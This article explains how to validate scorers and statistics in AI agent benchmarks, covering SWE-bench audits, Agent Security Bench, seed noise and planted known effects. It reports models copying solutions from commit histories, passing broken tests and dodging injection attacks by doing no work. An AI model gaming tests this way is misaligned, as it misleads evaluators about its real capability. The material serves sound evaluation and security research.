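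The script did so well because the benchmark's own code made the difficult decisions. It retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the records, and the model only filled in a template. Zhang and colleagues then gave the scorer three submissions with known contents:

| Submission | Score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Correct records | 0.987 |
| Invented records with a consistent report | 0.987 |
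| No records, with a well-formed report | 0.648 |

The scorer never compared the records with the true ones. To score correctness, for example, it checked whether the number of records matched the number the agent claimed to have submitted. When correct records came with a contradictory report, the score fell by 0.398.

Repairing only the scorer left all the models tied, because they still made none of the important decisions. The unrepaired scorer misgraded the models' mistakes even when they were given those decisions to make. With the scorer repaired and the decisions left to the models, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models. Some of that gap may be due to trouble copying out the final records rather than bad decisions about the unreliable service.

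### Correct solutions that fail

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real software projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the scorer runs two sets of tests on the agent's code. The first set must change from failing to passing, which shows that the agent fixed the problem. The second set must keep passing, which shows that the agent broke nothing else.

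The benchmark passes both basic checks almost by design. An agent that does nothing fails because unchanged code fails the first set of tests, and the original developer's fix passes because the tests were written for it. Neither run shows whether the scorer accepts a correct fix that differs from the developer's.

Benchmark tests can reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features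 that the description did not ask for.

These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit selected problems that o3 often failed. At least 16% of the 500 problems are flawed, since the audit found 82 flawed problems and did not examine 362 others. Selecting problems that o3 often failed also made the audit unlikely to find tests that were too lenient. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of the problems without a correct fix.

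Impossible problems can serve as null data, because a model that solves them must have got information from elsewhere. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description left out, and it correctly identified the software release the parameter belonged to. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen material about the fix during training.

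OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 broken (27.4%), and software engineers, in a separate review, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they don't measure how many broken tasks the filter missed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post by someone who checked the whole set, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

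The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so a model with that score passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, but the engineers named them as the main fault in only about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark). For the remaining passes, the model could have guessed what the tests required or had access to the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

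### Grading transcripts that people have labelled

When no program can recognise a correct answer, the scorer is often another language model. To test it, researchers collect transcripts from real agents, have people label each one as a success or a failure, and compare the labels with the scorer's results. People should label the transcripts before seeing those results, so that the results don't influence them. OpenAI's engineers similarly judged each task themselves before they saw the automatic analysis.

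The set needs both successes and failures, because the two kinds of error affect the score differently. If the scorer accepts a share *s* of true successes and a share *f* of true failures, an agent with a true success rate of *p* will appear to have a rate of

*s* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*)

If a scorer accepts 95% of successful runs (*s*) and 10% of failed runs (*f*), an agent with a true success rate of 20% appears to succeed 27% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% appears to succeed 44% of the time. The errors raise both scores and shrink the gap from 20 points to 17. A small set of labeled runs can't rule out errors of this size, since a scorer that correctly rejects all 30 failures in the set could still accept almost 10% of failures in general.

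The labelled set should include empty replies. Zhu and colleagues found that the language model that scores answers in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, accepted an empty reply whenever the listed answer was "N/A".

Errors in the answer key can also change rankings. Zhu and colleagues report that 11.65% of the reference answers in BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, are wrong. They recalculated the leaderboard by assuming that each wrong reference answer reverses the verdict. The leading system's score fell from 74.9% to between 66.8% and 71.4%, and its true rank could be anywhere from 1st to 13th. The assumption is rough, because a system that fails to match a wrong reference answer may be wrong too.

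Researchers can find errors in a scorer without any labels by checking its consistency, because two different decisions about the same evidence can't both be correct. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) asked seven language models to allow, block or question 98 proposed actions, and presented the same evidence in several orders. When the order changed, the most consistent model changed its decision on 7% of the proposals and the least consistent on 91%. When the order stayed the same, no model changed its decision on more than about 4%.

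### Failed requests scored as perfect security

An agent that does nothing gets the best score in a security benchmark. Bounite and Iklassov studied Agent Security Bench, which exposes an agent to 400 test attacks and reports the share that succeed. In four of their runs, the server rejected every request because the message format was incompatible. No request reached a model, yet the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0% for each run.

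A partial failure is harder to notice. With one defence switched on, the server rejected 71 of the 400 requests to Mistral-Nemo-12B. The benchmark counted all 71 as failed attacks and reported an attack success rate of 30.0%, almost the same as the 30.5% without the defence. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the defence raised the rate from 30.3% to 35.6%.

Bounite and Iklassov add a third verdict, "inconclusive", for runs that measured nothing. A known-answer test of this rule is to disconnect the model and check that the software reports no score.

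An agent can also avoid attacks by doing less. Another defence, a warning around the task, lowered the success rate of attacks on Mistral-Nemo-12B by about 26 points. But the agent also used tools in only 40.8% of cases, down from 94.6%, and it made no tool call in 69% of the attacks that the defence stopped. Evaluations need to report security scores alongside a measure of useful work on which an agent that does nothing scores zero.

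### Comparing a system with itself

Any difference between two runs of the same system is noise. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

Repeating a run exactly can hide the noise. Agent Security Bench is written in Python, which draws a random number called the hash seed each time a program starts. The seed affects the order of items in a set, a type of collection. The benchmark puts the names of the agent's tools into a set, so the seed determines the order in which the agent receives them.

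When Bounite and Iklassov repeated runs with the same seed, each of the seven agents on their own servers got the same verdicts as before. With a different seed, up to 17% of verdicts changed for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Most of those changes cancelled out, so its attack success rate varied by only 5 points across five seeds. The verdicts changed because the seed affected the order of the tools. Verdicts differed in 1,313 of the 15,331 comparisons where two seeds produced different orders, and in none of the 5,439 where the order happened to be the same.

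A null comparison with a fixed seed would find no differences and suggest perfect precision. Two systems usually run with different seeds, so the null runs should too. Sorting the tools alphabetically does not solve the problem, because a fixed order can favour one outcome. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 18.8 points higher with a sorted list than with a reversed one.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning moved results 11 to 58 times as much as rerunning the same prompt did.

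Bounite and Iklassov compared each undefended agent with itself under different seeds, which gave 52 pairs of runs. They used McNemar's test, which checks whether the cases where two runs' verdicts differ favour one run more than chance would explain. Three pairs differed significantly at the 5% level, where 2.6 would be expected by chance. This is reassuring but weak evidence. Even if the pairs were independent, 3 in 52 would be compatible with a false positive rate from about 1% to 16%, and these pairs are not independent because they share runs.

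The average may also hide a problem with particular agents. When Bounite and Iklassov repeatedly drew two single runs of the same agent, the test reported a difference in 22.3% of the draws for Llama-3.1-8B and 17.3% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. We would see about the same rates if the three significant pairs were two of Llama's ten and one of Mistral's six.

To remove the seed's influence, Bounite and Iklassov shuffled the tools separately for each case, using a random key that they recorded. Changing the seed then changed no verdicts for any of the seven agents. Changing the key still changes verdicts, but researchers can average over several keys.

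### How small a difference the test can detect

To measure how small a difference their tests could detect, Bounite and Iklassov planted defences of known strength. They took twelve finished runs of an undefended agent, each with its own key, and divided them at random into two groups. They picked a random set of cases and changed the verdicts in every run of one group to record those attacks as failed. They repeated this 2,000 times for each strength and counted how often a test reported a difference.

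The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each row is a detection curve, and the planted effect is the reduction in attack success rate, in percentage points.

| Runs per arm | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (McNemar's test) | 0.0% | 4.8% | 12.8% | 29.5% | 69.2% | 100% |
| 4 (randomization test) | 2.1% | 10.0% | 27.6% | 65.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 (randomization test) | 4.5% | 21.2% | 74.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

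With four runs per arm, the test nearly always missed a 1-point effect, found a 3-point effect about two-thirds of the time, and always found a 5-point effect. A researcher who used four runs per arm and found no effect could rule out a 5-point effect like the planted ones, but not a 2-point effect.

The randomization test divides the runs into two arms in every possible way, as in the example of the four school classes. Eight runs can form two arms of four in 70 ways, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 2/70, or 0.029. The next smallest is 4/70, or 0.057, which is above 0.05. The difference can therefore be significant only if all four runs in one arm score below all four in the other. With six runs per arm, there are 924 divisions, so the arms can overlap a little and still differ significantly.

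When nothing is planted, as in the first column, the test compares a random division of the runs with all possible divisions of the same runs. It can therefore report an effect in at most 2.9% of cases with four runs per arm and 5% with six, whatever the runs contain. The observed rates of 2.1% and 4.5% confirm that the test's code works, but Bounite and Iklassov warn that they do not estimate the false positive rate on new runs.

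### Choosing the number of runs

A researcher can use such curves to decide how many runs an experiment needs. Suppose a defence is worth adopting only if it lowers the attack success rate by at least 3 points. In 400 cases, that is 12 verdicts per run. The researcher then takes these steps:

1. Run the undefended agent several times, varying whatever will vary in the real comparison.
2. Divide the runs at random into two arms.
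3. In one arm, change successful attacks to failures until the average falls by 12 verdicts per run.
4. Apply the planned statistical test and note whether it reports a difference.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times to get the recovery rate.
6. If the rate is too low, add runs and start again.

For Llama-3.1-8B, six runs per arm are enough to reach a recovery rate of at least 80%. The rate was 29.5% with one run per arm, 65.0% with four and 100% with six. A run takes 0.5 to 2.4 hours on the graphics processors that Bounite and Iklassov used, so six runs per arm, twelve in total, take between 6 and 29 hours. Detecting a 2-point effect would need more than six runs per arm for Llama-3.1-8B, but six were always enough for Mistral-Nemo-12B, whose verdicts varied less.

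Step 3 is easy to get wrong. If the researcher marks 12 random cases as failed attacks, the success rate falls by only about 1.1 points, because about 62% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B fail anyway and most of the verdicts don't change. To lower the rate by 3 points, the researcher has to mark about 32 random cases or 12 successful attacks as failures. Bounite and Iklassov do not say how they scaled their random sets to reach the stated effects.

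The planted comparison should also include any correction for multiple tests. Bounite and Iklassov first planned to compare six combinations of agent and defence with four runs per arm. The smallest possible *p*-value was then 0.029, which becomes 0.17 after correction for six tests, so no result could have been significant, however large the effect. They noticed this and switched to six runs per arm. The curves in the table use the uncorrected 5% level, so an experiment with several comparisons would detect less than they show.

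A planted effect can also be more regular than a real one. Here the same attacks failed in every run of an arm, whereas a real defence may work only with some tool orders. The recovery rates are therefore probably somewhat higher than they would be for a real defence.

More runs did settle whether a real defence lowers Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate. The defence repeats the user's task after every tool result. In single runs, it lowered the rate by 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with another. Bounite and Iklassov then fixed a test in advance and ran the agent with and without the defence under eight new keys. Using the same keys for both conditions removed differences due to tool order alone, which had reached 1.6 points between two sets of undefended runs. The defence lowered the rate under all eight keys, by 4.8 points on average (corrected *p* = 0.016).

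### Planting effects before the scorer

Bounite and Iklassov changed verdicts that the scorer had already given, so their curves test only the statistics. The recovery rates would be the same even if the scorer were accepting empty answers. Labels attached in memory have a similar limitation, because they skip the script that loads them.

A researcher can also test the scorer by replacing transcripts of successful attempts with transcripts that people have labelled as failures, then scoring the whole set again. To test the agent's code as well, the researcher can make the agent do nothing on 12 tasks that it normally solves. In a set of 400 tasks, the reported success rate should then fall by 3 percentage points. If the scorer marks four of the 12 empty attempts as successful, the rate falls by only 2 points. With noise like Llama-3.1-8B's and four runs per arm, this smaller fall would reduce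 the recovery rate from 65% to about 28%.

### Keeping planted cases out of the results

Known-answer runs can contaminate the real ones. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scorer finds the correct final state by running the reference solution in the agent's own environment, and never undoes the changes. Scoring an attempt after the session has ended therefore checks the reference solution's work instead of the agent's.

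The paper proposes tests for this kind of fault. Scoring an attempt twice should give the same verdict and leave the same state behind, and the order in which the software scores attempts should make no difference. An agent that says the required words without doing the work should fail.

The simplest protection is to give every known-answer run its own copy of the environment and write changed verdicts to a separate file. Each planted record should carry a label, and the program that produces the published table should stop with an error if its input contains that label. The researcher can also calculate the real scores from the original logs before and after planting and check that they match exactly.

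The published report should include scores for the reference solution and the do-nothing agent, but in a separate table so they can't enter an average or a ranking. The real comparison should use new runs, not the ones used to decide how many were needed, as Bounite and Iklassov did with their eight new keys.
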